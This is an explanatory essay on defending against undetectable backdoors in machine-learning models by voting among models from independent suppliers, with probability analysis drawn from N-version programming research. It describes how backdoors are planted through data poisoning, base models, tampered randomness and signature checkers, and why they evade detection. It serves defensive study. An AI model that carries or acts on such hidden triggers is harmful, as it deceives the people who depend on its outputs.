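# Using models from independent suppliers to guard against undetectable backdoors

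## What is an undetectable backdoor, and how could several models help?

A backdoor in a machine-learning model is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a feature chosen by an attacker. For example, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, trained a network to classify photographs of US traffic signs as stop signs, speed limits or warnings. Its average accuracy on ordinary photographs was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for an honestly trained network. When a yellow square the size of a Post-it note appeared on a stop sign, the network classified the sign as a speed limit about nine times in ten. The researchers then stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office, and the network classified the photograph as a speed limit with 95% confidence.

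The yellow square is the trigger, the input feature that activates the backdoor. The false reading is the payload, the output or action the attacker wants. A buyer who tests the network on new photographs will find it accurate, because none of them contains the square.

A more careful buyer could in principle find the yellow square by searching for small patches that change the network's answer. But cryptography makes it possible to build backdoors that, under standard assumptions, no efficient search of that kind can find. One response is to obtain several models from different suppliers, run them all on the same input, and act only on answers that enough of them agree on. This protection depends on how different the models are, because an attacker who gets the same backdoor into most of them controls what they agree on.

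### Where a backdoor can enter

The simplest way to plant a backdoor is through the training data. Gu and colleagues did this by adding photographs with the yellow square and a false label to the training set. In a smaller experiment on handwritten digits, the attack worked even when the doctored images made up 10% of the set. A contractor who runs the whole training process can also change the learning settings or write the network's weights (the numbers that determine what it computes) by hand.

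Many developers build their products by further training a pretrained model, called a base model, and a backdoor can survive that training. When Gu and colleagues retrained a backdoored US network on clean photographs of Swedish signs, the new network correctly classified 74.9% of clean test images but only 61.6% of those with the trigger. *Regula Sub-rosa* (2019) describes a more effective attack. The attacker had a public set of German traffic signs and a handful of photographs of American stop signs, but no access to the victim's data or training. The attacker planted the backdoor in a base model, and the attack succeeded every time in the American sign reader built from it.

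The remaining entry point is the tools that turn data into a model: software libraries, compilers and random-number generators. In one of the constructions described next, the attacker needs to control only the random numbers.

### The 2022 constructions

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) treats the subject mathematically. Its running example is a bank that pays an outside firm to train a model for approving loans. The firm keeps a secret key and could sell customers a service that changes a few insignificant digits of their application so that the model always approves it.

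The formal definition compares two training procedures. The honest one returns a model. The dishonest one returns a model and a key, and anyone with the key can change any input slightly so that the model's answer flips. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient algorithm $A$ that tries to tell the two kinds of model apart, the difference

$$\left|\Pr[A(\text{clean model})=1]-\Pr[A(\text{backdoored model})=1]\right|$$

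is negligible, which means that it shrinks faster than one over any polynomial as the size of the problem, $n$, grows. "Efficient" means that the running time of $A$ is itself at most polynomial in $n$. A tester with unlimited computing time could succeed, but no such tester exists.

The strength of undetectability depends on what the tester $A$ can see. Under black-box undetectability, $A$ can only submit inputs and read the outputs. Under white-box undetectability, $A$ also has every weight, the architecture and the training data. Goldwasser and colleagues gave a construction for each.

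The black-box construction uses digital signatures. In a signature scheme, the holder of a secret key can sign a message, anyone can check the signature with a matching public key, and nobody without the secret key can forge one. The attacker adds a signature checker to the model alongside the normal classifier. The checker treats a small part of the input, such as the least significant digits, as a possible signature on the rest. On an ordinary input, those digits do not form a valid signature, so the model outputs the classifier's answer. To use the backdoor, the attacker signs the rest of the input and writes the signature into those digits, and the checker then determines the output.

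To trigger this backdoor by trying inputs, a tester would have to forge a signature. The guarantee therefore rests only on the very mild assumption that one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute and hard to invert), and it holds for any kind of classifier. People who see triggered inputs cannot learn to make new ones either. The guarantee does not cover someone who inspects the model's weights, where the signature checker is easy to find, as Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) note in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*. In practice, a camera would also blur any message in the smallest digits of an image. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest using error-correcting codes to make the trigger survive some noise.

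For the white-box construction they turned to a simpler type of model, which uses random Fourier features. Such a model passes the input $x$ through a layer of random weights that training never changes, and then learns only how to add up the results:

$$h(x)=\operatorname{sgn}\Big(\sum_i w_i\cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i,x\rangle+b_i)\big)\Big)$$

An honest trainer draws each weight vector $g_i$ from a Gaussian distribution. The attacker first picks a secret vector $k$ and then draws each $g_i$ so that its dot product with $k$ is very close to a whole number plus one half. Adding $k$ to the input then shifts every cosine by half a turn, so every cosine and their sum change sign, and the model's answer flips. The attacker runs the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers.

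Anyone who does not know $k$ would have to solve a problem called continuous learning with errors to tell the doctored vectors from ordinary Gaussian ones. That problem is at least as hard as certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), which much of the cryptography designed to withstand quantum computers also relies on. The paper also gives a version of the backdoor for networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs, a standard type of artificial neuron. That version relies on a different assumption, that it is hard to find a sparse pattern in noisy data.

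The drawback of white-box secrecy here is that the trigger is the same for every input. Anyone who obtains one triggered input and its original can subtract one from the other to recover $k$, and then use it at will.

### What the proofs leave open

These results prove that a trainer with the right access could plant such a backdoor, but they do not show that any model in use contains one. Goldwasser and colleagues call the random-feature construction a proof of concept. They left open whether the backdoor would survive further training of all the layers, which most networks undergo in practice. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, report another weakness: someone without the key can efficiently find input changes at least as powerful as the ones the key provides, so the key in that construction gives its owner no real advantage.

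Later work has moved closer to the models people use, but each method has drawbacks. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, by Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues, extends the backdoors to language models using program obfuscation, which scrambles a program so that nobody can read how it works. Bogdanov and colleagues consider that method far from practical. Their own construction covers deep networks whose first layer is random and fixed, and even unlimited computing power gives a tester almost no help in detecting the backdoor. However, the key only lets the attacker make two very different inputs produce nearly the same output.

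The result closest to road signs comes from *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, in which Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in pretrained image classifiers, including some for German traffic signs. On a standard set of small photographs, their attack worked more than 93% of the time, and across all their tests three existing detectors did little better than guessing. They also offer a proof of white-box undetectability, but Eggen and colleagues object that it compares the backdoored model with a copy of the original with random noise added, not with the original itself. The objection seems fair, because a buyer who expects ordinary trained weights might notice the noise, even if it doesn't reveal whether there is a backdoor. Eggen and colleagues propose their own attack on modern image networks, and they conjecture, but do not prove, that it is undetectable.

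The random-feature backdoor does not seem to require special cryptographic software. In *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026) built it with two free and widely used Python libraries. Their statistical tests found no difference between clean and backdoored models, but such tests cannot establish undetectability, which depends on the lattice assumption.

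An attacker's point of access matters more than their tools. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) proved that attackers who can act only through the labels of poisoned training examples cannot install a trigger rule with cryptographic strength. If a model can learn the rule from labelled examples, a defender with as many labelled examples can learn it by the same training. If the rule is too hard to learn, the model will not learn it either. Experiments on four language models fitted this pattern, with the attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction rising together when the secret behind the rule was simple, and both staying at chance when it was cryptographically hard.

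This offers limited reassurance, because the defender needs examples of the trigger. Without them, a test team may completely miss even an ordinary backdoor planted by data poisoning. To plant a cryptographic backdoor, an attacker needs access to something other than the labels, and the known constructions tamper with the training randomness or the weights. In practice, the attacker is therefore likely to be the supplier or whoever controls the supplier's tools.

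If testing cannot find a backdoor, the remaining option is to limit what it can do. Goldwasser and colleagues suggested averaging a model's answers over many noisy copies of the input, so that a trigger smaller than the noise has little effect. An attacker who knows the noise level can design a larger trigger. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) showed that in some settings a defender can provably weaken or remove a backdoor without detecting it or having access to the weights. Running several models side by side is a similar defence, because nobody has to know in advance which model has been tampered with.

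### N-version programming

Engineers have long run several copies of a computer so that a failed chip in one does not stop the system. But copying a program also copies its bugs. *Software Fault Tolerance* (Avizienis, 1990) describes a solution called N-version programming, which Algirdas Avizienis began to work on at UCLA in 1975 and developed with Liming Chen. Two or more teams write the same program from the same specification, without contact, and the finished versions run together. In 1834 the writer Dionysius Lardner had already recommended giving a calculation to "separate and independent computers", preferably using different methods.

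Another component, the voter, compares the versions' outputs and produces one result or none. With three versions, two that agree can outvote the third. With two, the voter can detect a disagreement but can't determine which version is right, so the system has to shut down safely or hand over to another procedure. Producing no result because too few versions agree is called abstention. The voter also needs a rule for what counts as agreement, such as how far two numbers may differ.

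Engineers call this use of components made in different ways "diverse redundancy", and they have long used it in critical systems. Avizienis mentions the flight-control computers of the Boeing 737-300 and of Airbus airliners, and Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, adds nuclear plant protection. Bishop describes diversity as a protection against uncertainty that should be used more heavily as the uncertainty or the possible harm grows.

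The method breaks down in a common-mode failure, when a shared cause makes several versions fail on the same input. If most versions make the same mistake, the voter outputs it as the consensus. Avizienis called the routes by which this happens "fault leaks", and they could be as ordinary as a casual conversation, a flawed manual or the same faulty compiler. To prevent them, the UCLA projects barred teams from talking to one another. Teams sent their questions in writing to a coordinating team, which kept the records in case two versions later turned out to have related faults. The approach still depended on what its inventors called a "fundamental conjecture", that independent work makes identical faults much rarer, and experiments in the 1980s put that in doubt.

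The test team cannot find the backdoor's trigger, but the attacker must reveal it to use it. A model without that backdoor will then answer differently from the one that has it.

Suppose a car has three sign readers and one of them contains the yellow-square backdoor. At a stop sign with a sticker on it, one reader reports a speed limit and two report a stop sign, so the voter outputs a stop sign. With only two readers, the voter would abstain and the car could slow down. The cryptographic backdoors should behave similarly. The secret vector $k$ works because the attacker built one model's weights around it, and it is just a small disturbance to a model with independently drawn weights. A valid signature triggers nothing in a model that has no signature checker.

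A backdoor makes the models disagree only when an input contains the trigger. Comparing the models before use does not help in the same way, because test inputs do not contain the trigger, and there is a proof that no efficient comparison can detect some backdoors. Disagreement also does not prove an attack, because clean models make mistakes and a sticker on a sign may confuse them too.

Backdoors are worse than bugs in one respect. Programmers do not try to make the same mistake as their competitors, but an attacker who knows that a voter is in place has a strong reason to put the same trigger into several models, and will look for whatever those models have in common.

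### The layers at which models can differ

For N-version programs, Avizienis listed six things a project could require to differ: the staff and their training, the algorithms, the development methods, the programming languages, the tools, and the testing. Much of what a machine-learning model does comes from data and earlier models rather than from its programmers, so the list for models is somewhat different, and five layers matter most.

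- **Supplier.** Separate organisations have separate staff and separate control over the finished weights. This protects against a dishonest firm or employee who tampers with one product.
- **Data.** Two suppliers may collect their own examples, or may both download the same public dataset. If someone has poisoned that dataset, both models can learn the same trigger.
- **Base model.** Suppliers that start from the same pretrained model can both inherit its backdoor, as the attack in *Regula Sub-rosa* illustrates.
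- **Tools.** Suppliers often use the same training software, including the code that generates random numbers.
- **Hardware.** Models may run on processors of different designs or on identical ones, and identical processors can share a design fault.

The random-feature construction shows why the tools layer matters. Two honest suppliers could use the same compromised random-number library, which would build the same secret $k$ into both models. Even if the suppliers trained on different data and the library drew fresh weights each time, so that the models had no weights in common, adding $k$ to an input would still flip both answers. This case is hypothetical and requires both models to represent their inputs in the same way, but it means that a buyer cannot rule out a shared backdoor by checking that the models' weights differ.

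Independently sourced models, meaning models made by different organisations, are guaranteed to differ only at the supplier layer. Differences at the other four layers need separate evidence, and the buyer is in a weaker position than the UCLA coordinators, who could forbid contact between teams and read all the correspondence. A company that licenses models from two suppliers usually has no say over which datasets, base models or libraries they use, and may not be told.

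## How much does a vote reduce the risk?

A buyer who cannot see how suppliers built their models can still calculate how much a vote would reduce the risk under stated assumptions. The easiest way is to assume first that the suppliers have nothing in common, then account for any connections between them.

### Three unconnected suppliers

Suppose a system runs three models from three suppliers and acts on any answer that at least two of them give. Each model contains a backdoor with probability $p$, and a backdoor in one makes a backdoor in another neither more nor less likely. There are three ways for exactly two models to have backdoors, each with probability $p^2(1-p)$, and all three have them with probability $p^3$. Backdoored models therefore form a majority with probability

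$$3p^2(1-p)+p^3$$

If $p$ is 0.01, a value chosen only for illustration, the result is about 0.0003, which is about 34 times lower than the risk of relying on one model. The reduction is larger when $p$ is smaller (about 330-fold at $p=0.001$) and disappears at $p=0.5$. When $p$ is above 0.5, most models probably have backdoors, so voting increases the risk.

*Diversity, Safety and Security in Embedded Systems* (Gashi, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2016) derives an equivalent formula for a motor controller with three encrypted channels, where some manufacturers' encryption components may have hidden flaws known to an attacker. It also covers cases with few manufacturers to choose from. If only one manufacturer's component is flawed and each channel uses a different manufacturer, the attacker can never win the vote. If two of five are flawed, a buyer who picks three at random has a 30% chance of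 a flawed majority under the paper's formula, compared with a 40% chance of a flawed component when buying from one. Using two manufacturers for the three channels is no safer than using one, because whoever supplies two of the channels controls the vote. The same would apply to three AI products if two of them came from one supplier.

Even 0.0003 is an overestimate, because it includes every case in which two models have backdoors of any kind. Two unrelated attackers would probably choose different triggers, so an input would activate only one backdoor and the other two models would outvote the affected one. If the backdoors shared a trigger but had different payloads, the three models could give three different answers, and the system would abstain. To control the vote, an attacker needs one input that makes two models give the same wrong answer. Someone who planted both backdoors could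 arrange this by giving them the same trigger or, if the input has room, by putting both triggers in it.

### Adding a shared route

Safety engineers use a simple method called the beta-factor model to account for causes that make several components fail at once. Rausand and Lundteigen's *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)* traces the model to K. N. Fleming in 1975 and calls it perhaps the most commonly used approach across industries. The model attributes a fraction $\beta$ of each component's failures to causes that make every component fail together, and the rest to causes that affect only that component.

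For the three models, the shared part might be a poisoned dataset that all the suppliers use. With $q=(1-\beta)p$ as the chance that a given model acquires a backdoor separately, the chance of a backdoored majority becomes

$$\beta p+(1-\beta p)\left[3q^2(1-q)+q^3\right]$$

If $p$ is still 0.01 and a tenth of it comes from the shared route, the first term is 0.001 and the second is about 0.00024. The total is about 0.00124, so voting reduces the risk about eightfold instead of 34-fold. The shared route accounts for about four fifths of the remaining risk.

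Adding more models barely helps. The total is 0.00101 with five models, of which three must agree, and 0.00100 with seven models, of which four must agree. Without a shared route, five models would cut the risk about 1,000-fold and seven about 29,000-fold. With one, the reduction cannot exceed $1/\beta$, which is tenfold here, however many models are used. Changing the voting rule does not help either. Rausand and Lundteigen point out that the shared term stays the same however the components vote, because the method assumes that a common cause takes out all of them.

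A buyer should therefore usually spend money on the shared route first. If every supplier improved its security enough to halve the separate risk, from 0.009 to 0.0045, the total would fall only from 0.00124 to 0.00106. Halving the risk from the shared dataset instead would lower the total to 0.00074.

$\beta$ is hard to estimate. *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* (Littlewood, 1996) cites values between 0.07 and 0.4 from earlier work on hardware. In the three-model example, a $\beta$ of 0.07 would give a gain of about tenfold, and a $\beta$ of 0.4 would give a gain of less than two and a half. Under IEC 61508, a widely used safety standard, engineers estimate $\beta$ with a checklist of 37 questions. The resulting values range from 0.5% to 5% for the computers that make the safety decision, and from 1% to 10% for sensors and the devices that carry the decision out. Rausand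 and Lundteigen report criticism that the scores behind these values seem arbitrary and are unexplained. None of these figures concerns AI suppliers, for whom $\beta$ depends on which datasets, base models and tools they share.

Littlewood also questions whether $\beta$ stays constant as components improve. Making each component more reliable may leave the common causes untouched, and the shared fraction would then grow. This seems likely for AI suppliers. A company that vets its staff and guards its weights reduces its own contribution to $p$, but these measures don't protect it from a poisoned dataset that the other suppliers also download.

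### Why separate work does not make failures independent

To use the beta-factor method, someone has to put a number on the common causes. Research on N-version software in the 1980s showed that failures can coincide even when the teams never communicate. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, considered all the programs that developers might write to a given specification. Let $X$ be an input drawn at random from normal use, and let $\theta(x)$ be the share of those programs that fail on a particular input $x$. Two teams that work separately are like two independent draws from this population, so both their programs fail on $x$ with probability $\theta(x)^2$. Averaging over the inputs gives

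$$P(\text{both fail})=E[\theta(X)^2]=\big(E[\theta(X)]\big)^2+\operatorname{Var}[\theta(X)]$$

Here $E$ is the average over inputs, and $\operatorname{Var}$ is the variance, which measures how much the difficulty differs from one input to another. The squared average is the probability that both programs would fail if their failures were independent. A variance cannot be negative, so on average the pair never does better than it would with independent failures, and it does equally well only if all inputs are equally hard. When one program fails on an unknown input, the input is probably hard, so the other program is more likely to fail too.

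Two programs can fail together far more often than they would if their failures were independent. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives a toy example with five possible inputs and four possible programs. One input makes up 99% of use, and every program handles it correctly. The other four are rare, and between 10% and 70% of programs fail on them. A single program fails with probability 0.0058. If failures were independent, two programs would fail together with probability 0.0000336, but the true figure is 0.0037, about 110 times higher.

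A shared route produces the same pattern. Littlewood describes a similar result for hardware by the engineer R. P. Hughes, in which operating conditions take the place of inputs. If one pump fails to start, conditions are probably harsh, so its twin is more likely to fail too. For AI suppliers, let $\theta$ be the chance that a model contains the backdoor, given the state of the supply chain. In the earlier example, there is a 0.001 probability that someone has poisoned the shared dataset, in which case $\theta$ is 1. Otherwise, $\theta$ is 0.009. The probability that two models both contain the backdoor is then 0.00108, of which the variance of $\theta$ accounts for 0.00098.

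Eckhardt and Lee also studied majority votes. In one of their illustrations, using five versions instead of one made failure about 100 times less likely, but if the versions had failed independently, it would have become more than 100,000 times less likely. They also found that adding versions can make failure more likely. On an input that defeats 60% of programs, one program fails 60% of the time, a majority of three fails 65% of the time, and a majority of five fails 68% of the time. As the number of versions grows, a vote becomes almost certain to go wrong on any input that defeats more than half of all programs. If an attacker gets the same backdoor into most of the models on the market, the triggered input becomes such an input, and adding more models to the vote makes the attack more likely to succeed.

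### What deliberate differences can add

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that all teams draw from the same population of programs. Littlewood and Miller (1989) extended the analysis to teams that have to work in different ways, for example in different programming languages. If $\theta_A(x)$ is the probability that a program written by method A fails on input $x$, and $\theta_B(x)$ is the same for method B, then

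$$P(\text{both fail})=E[\theta_A(X)]\,E[\theta_B(X)]+\operatorname{Cov}[\theta_A(X),\theta_B(X)]$$

The covariance, $\operatorname{Cov}$, is positive if inputs that are hard for A tend to be hard for B too. It is negative if A tends to succeed where B fails, and then the pair does better than it would if their failures were independent.

A made-up example shows how this might work for suppliers. Suppose attackers bribe an insider half the time and poison data the other half. Supplier A falls to 10% of insider attacks and 1% of data attacks, and supplier B's rates are the reverse, so each falls to 5.5% of attacks on average. An attack succeeds against both 0.10% of the time, compared with 0.30% if their failures were independent, because each supplier is strong where the other is weak. If both had supplier A's rates, each would still fall to 5.5% of attacks on average, but an attack would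 succeed against both 0.51% of the time.

A buyer should therefore look for suppliers with different weaknesses, but should also consider how secure each supplier is. *Modelling software design diversity* points out that a second method can be so much less reliable than the first that using the first method twice would be safer. An obscure supplier with poor security might be very different from the market leader and still be a bad choice.

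Making the components deliberately different also helps less reliably in a two-of-three vote than in a system that fails only when every component fails. Littlewood and Miller found no simple rule for the best arrangement of a two-of-three system that did not depend on conditions nobody can verify in practice. According to *Modelling software design diversity*, a two-of-three system built by different methods can even be worse than one without diversity.

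This could happen with AI models. Suppose that suppliers 1 and 2 share a dataset, suppliers 2 and 3 share a base model, and suppliers 1 and 3 share a software library. Each of these shared items has a 0.1% chance of carrying a backdoor. Every model depends on two of them, so its risk is about 0.2%. But a backdoor in any one of the three items gives the attacker two votes, so the risk to the whole system is about 0.3%. The buyer would be safer with a single model, even though nothing is common to all three suppliers. If all three models had to agree, no single poisoned item would be enough.

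These quantities are hard to measure even for ordinary software, because estimating $\theta$ would take many separately written programs. The Centre for Software Reliability's *Research on Diversity and Software Fault Tolerance at the CSR* describes a more direct approach, which is to run the whole system until it has gone long enough without failing. By the calculation in *Modelling software design diversity*, about 4,600 inputs in a row without a failure would justify 99% confidence that the system fails no more than once in a thousand inputs. This kind of testing does not work for a backdoor, because ordinary inputs lack the trigger.

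### When the attacker chooses

All of these calculations treat compromise as a matter of chance, but attacks are deliberate. Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, report that many security specialists reject probabilities because attackers know what they are doing and the key events never repeat. Engineers had heard a similar objection twenty years earlier about software bugs, which are called "systematic" because a program that fails on an input once will fail on it every time.

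They reply that a failure is not predictable just because someone causes it deliberately. The system's owner does not know who will attack, when, or by what route, and the attacker does not know everything about the system. Probability here expresses how strongly someone believes that an event will happen, so it can apply to an event that happens only once. They also ask how else anyone could decide that a system is "sufficiently secure".

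The reply is a convincing defence of reasoning with probabilities, but it does not supply the numbers. Littlewood and Strigini accept this. They think statistics can help forecast vandalism by large crowds, but that extrapolation is close to impossible for one-off attacks by hostile governments. A government is the kind of attacker that might plant a cryptographic backdoor in a commercial model, so for such attacks the calculations are more useful for comparing designs than for predicting how often an attack will succeed. For example, the conclusion that a shared route limits the benefit of extra models holds for a wide range of values of $p$ and $\beta$.

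Deliberate attack changes which assumptions are reasonable, because an attacker who knows about the vote will go after several suppliers at once. Suppose there is a 2% chance that a capable attacker targets all three suppliers, and that each attempt succeeds half the time. Each model then has a 1% chance of containing a backdoor, as before. But the attacker also has a 1% chance of compromising at least two of the three, so the vote doesn't reduce the risk at all. If the chance of an attack were 10% but each attempt succeeded only 10% of the time, each model would still have a 1% risk, and the vote would cut the system's risk to 0.28%. In both cases the suppliers share no data or tools, but their risks are linked because the same attacker targets all of them. The vote helps only to the extent that each supplier is hard to compromise.

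Gashi and colleagues found the same thing when they studied the effort an attacker would need. Their attacker searches for secret encryption keys by trial and error, and has to find two different keys instead of one to control the vote. For a 2% chance of success, finding two keys takes about ten times as much effort as finding one. The ratio falls to about three for a 20% chance and to two for certainty. These figures assume that finding one key doesn't help the attacker find the other. Two AI suppliers may use the same cloud provider or the same contractors, in which case the second break-in could take much less effort than the first.

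The attacker also chooses how to attack. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of an internet service that runs on several servers. If each server has its own well-chosen password, an attacker has to guess all of them, so the effort grows with the number of servers. If the attacker finds a defect that opens a back door in every server, the extra servers add almost no work. An attacker targeting a vote among models would similarly compare the effort of compromising the two weakest suppliers with the effort of poisoning something the suppliers share, and choose the easier option.

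Finally, the attacker chooses the input. Eckhardt and Lee's formula averages over normal use, so an input that almost never occurs hardly affects the result. A backdoor's trigger may never occur in normal use, but the attacker can present it whenever it is worth doing. Protection therefore depends on how the models behave on the worst input. The attacker also chooses the method of attack. In the example of the two suppliers that are both weak against insiders, an attack succeeds against both 0.51% of the time on average, but an attacker who always bribes insiders succeeds 1% of the time. If the suppliers have opposite weaknesses, the figure is 0.10% whichever method the attacker uses. Littlewood and Strigini recommend measuring defences separately for each type of attack, because attackers control the mix of attacks.

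### Mistakes by clean models

An attacker may not need a second backdoor, because clean models also make mistakes. Suppose three models vote on a yes/no question, such as whether to approve a loan. One has a backdoor, and the two clean models are each wrong 5% of the time. With only two possible answers, any mistake by a clean model on a triggered input is a vote for the attacker, and one such vote is enough for the attack to win. If the clean models err independently, at least one of them is wrong in $1-0.95^2$, or 9.75%, of cases. If they are always wrong on the same inputs, the attack wins in only 5% of cases.

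Shared mistakes therefore help the defender when one model is backdoored, although they usually make a vote less accurate. With three clean models and no attack, the majority would be wrong in only 0.7% of cases if the models' mistakes were independent, and in 5% if they were identical. A buyer who picks models whose errors rarely coincide will get better answers on ordinary inputs, but if one model is backdoored, a clean model will more often make the mistake that gives the attacker a majority.

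An attack is less likely to succeed when there are many possible answers, because a clean model has to make the particular mistake the attacker wants. With ten possible answers and mistakes spread evenly among the nine wrong ones, the attack would succeed about 1.1% of the time. In practice some mistakes are more likely than others. For example, a speed limit sign of 30 is easier to confuse with one of 80 than with a stop sign. An attacker can also add the trigger to an input that is already difficult, such as a dirty sign in poor light. If each clean model is wrong on 30% of such inputs and their errors are independent, the attack on the yes/no task succeeds 51% of the time. A model's average accuracy can therefore be a poor guide to how well it will help outvote a backdoored one.

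### How many models should have to agree?

A stricter voting rule makes it harder for an attacker to cause harm but easier to stop the system. If $k$ of $n$ models must agree, an attacker needs backdoors in $k$ of them to choose the output. The attacker can force an abstention by leaving fewer than $k$ clean models, which takes $n-k+1$ backdoors. The two numbers add up to $n+1$, so with $n$ fixed, raising one lowers the other.

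The table gives both numbers for several rules, assuming that clean models answer correctly. It also shows how many systems out of a million would be expected to have enough backdoors for an attacker to cause harm, if each model has a 1% risk of being backdoored. The last column assumes that a tenth of this risk comes from a route shared by all the models. With a single model, the expected number would be 10,000 in either case.

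| Votes needed | Backdoors needed to cause harm | Backdoors needed to force a stop | Harm possible, per million (no shared route) | Harm possible, per million (shared route) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 2 | 2 | 1 | 100 | 1,081 |
| 2 of 3 | 2 | 2 | 298 | 1,241 |
| 3 of 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1,001 |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 | 10 | 1,007 |
| 4 of 5 | 4 | 2 | 0.05 | 1,000 |
| 4 of 7 | 4 | 4 | 0.3 | 1,000 |

Requiring two models to agree protects better against harm than a two-of-three vote, and it costs less. Adding a third model gives an attacker who needs to control two models three possible pairs to choose from instead of one. However, the third model lets the system keep working when one model is wrong. With only two, an attacker who controls one model can make the system shut itself down, as Gashi and colleagues note for a similar design in which two channels check each other.

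Clean models also cause stops when they make mistakes. If clean models each err independently on 5% of yes/no questions, two of them disagree 9.5% of the time, and three fail to reach unanimity 14% of the time. A two-of-three vote on a yes/no question always produces an answer, but it gives no warning when a backdoored model and a mistaken clean model form a majority. When one of three models is backdoored, requiring unanimity is much stronger, because both clean models would have to be wrong for a wrong answer to pass. That happens in 0.25% of cases if their errors are independent. If they always err together, it happens in 5% of cases, the same as under the two-of-three rule.

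Adding suppliers also raises the chance that at least one is compromised. If each model has a 1% risk, the chance is about 2% with two models and 3% with three. This matters if every model sees the same confidential data, because one compromised model could leak it. Gashi and colleagues calculated that, for their motor controller, when flaws are rare, using three different manufacturers is worthwhile only if a hijacked vote would do more than twice as much harm as a leak. This will usually be true for a system that controls dangerous machinery, but it may not be for one that summarises medical records.

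The choice of rule depends mostly on what happens when the system stops. A car that slows down when its sign readers disagree loses a little time, and a bank can pass a disputed loan application to a member of staff. Both could use a strict rule if the driver or the bank can cope with frequent stops, including those an attacker causes on purpose. Eckhardt and Lee were considering flight control. They assumed that an aircraft in flight has no safe state to fall back on, so they counted any loss of a majority as a failure. Without a safe state, a two-of-two rule lets a single backdoor cause a disaster, and the designer needs at least three models.

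## Do independently made versions fail independently?

How much a vote helps depends on how often separately made versions fail on the same input. Researchers have measured this in computer programs since the 1980s, and more recently in language models' answers. They studied ordinary mistakes rather than backdoors, so their results apply most directly to a vote that nobody is attacking.

### The Knight–Leveson experiment

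For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson gave the same specification to students at two universities, in Virginia and California, and received 27 programs. The task, which came from an aerospace company, was to read simulated radar points, check 15 geometric conditions and decide whether to launch an interceptor at a possible missile. They told the students not to discuss the work with each other, and answered questions about the specification only by email.

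Every program first had to pass 200 random tests. Each program got a different set, so that the tests would not remove the same faults from all of them. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests. A program failed on an input if it crashed or got any of its 241 outputs wrong. Most of the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs.

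To find out whether joint failures were more common than chance would predict, Knight and Leveson started from each program's own failure rate, $p_i$. If the programs failed independently, the probability that two or more fail on a given input would be

$$P_{\text{more}}=1-\prod_i(1-p_i)-\sum_i p_i\prod_{j\neq i}(1-p_j)$$

The first product is the probability that no program fails, and the sum is the probability that exactly one does. With the published failure rates, the formula predicts about 126 joint failures in a million inputs, but there were 1,255, about 100 standard deviations more. On two inputs, eight programs failed together.

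Shared teaching at one university does not explain these joint failures, because programs from different universities also failed together. One Virginia program failed 2,297 times and one California program failed 936 times. If their failures had been independent, the two would have failed together about twice, but they did so 325 times.

About half of the 45 faults involved more than one program. For example, a program can check whether three points lie on a straight line by measuring the angle at one of them. The angle is 180 degrees if that point lies between the other two, and zero if it does not. More than one student forgot one of these cases. As a result, one of their programs failed 231 times and another failed 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did.

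Programs with the same mistake did not always fail on the same inputs. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives the wrong answer in borderline cases because computers round numbers. The mistake made each program fail between 71 and 206 times, but two or more of them failed on the same input only eight times.

Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem are harder than others, which is also the idea behind Eckhardt and Lee's formula. When they asked the students which parts had given them the most trouble, the answers were surprisingly similar. Another possibility is that testing removes unusual mistakes first and leaves the common ones.

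### The dispute with the defenders of N-version programming

Algirdas Avizienis and several of his former students rejected the result. They argued that the experiment had not followed the N-version method properly because it used classroom programmers, had no development standards, did too little testing and used too small a problem. In their own project at UCLA, they had found only one identical pair among the 82 faults removed before acceptance.

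In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson pointed out that their programs failed less often than those in the UCLA experiments that had published failure rates. The UCLA project with the 82 faults had published no failure rates, and they could find no sign that anyone had tested its six programs for independence. They also objected to counting identical faults, because a voter compares outputs, and many joint failures in their experiment came from faults that looked unrelated and were in different parts of the programs.

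The reply is persuasive on these points. The critics may have been right that a stricter process would remove many shared mistakes, but they had no data on joint failures to support that claim. A later NASA-led experiment, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, used 20 programs from four universities. According to Knight and Leveson, its team included one of the critics and, like them, found that failures were not independent.

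Knight and Leveson concluded only that calculations assuming independence can be far too optimistic. They did not claim that N-version programming fails, and they had studied one small program, written mostly by people with little professional experience. Overly optimistic calculations matter most where the required reliability is extreme. The US regulator's standard for critical aircraft systems works out in practice at no more than one failure in a billion hours. Butler and Finelli, two NASA researchers, argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence at such levels.

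### The same task, forty years later

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents, which are language models equipped to write, run and correct code. They combined five agent products and 23 models with three programming languages to get 69 attempts at the original specification. Of these, 48 passed the 200 tests and were then run on a million random inputs.

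The table compares the two experiments. A trio is any three programs that vote, and it fails when at least two of them fail. The trio figure for 1986 and the figures for independent failures follow from the published failure counts, except the 115, which Ron and colleagues calculated.

| Per million inputs | Students, 1986 | AI agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Programs tested | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
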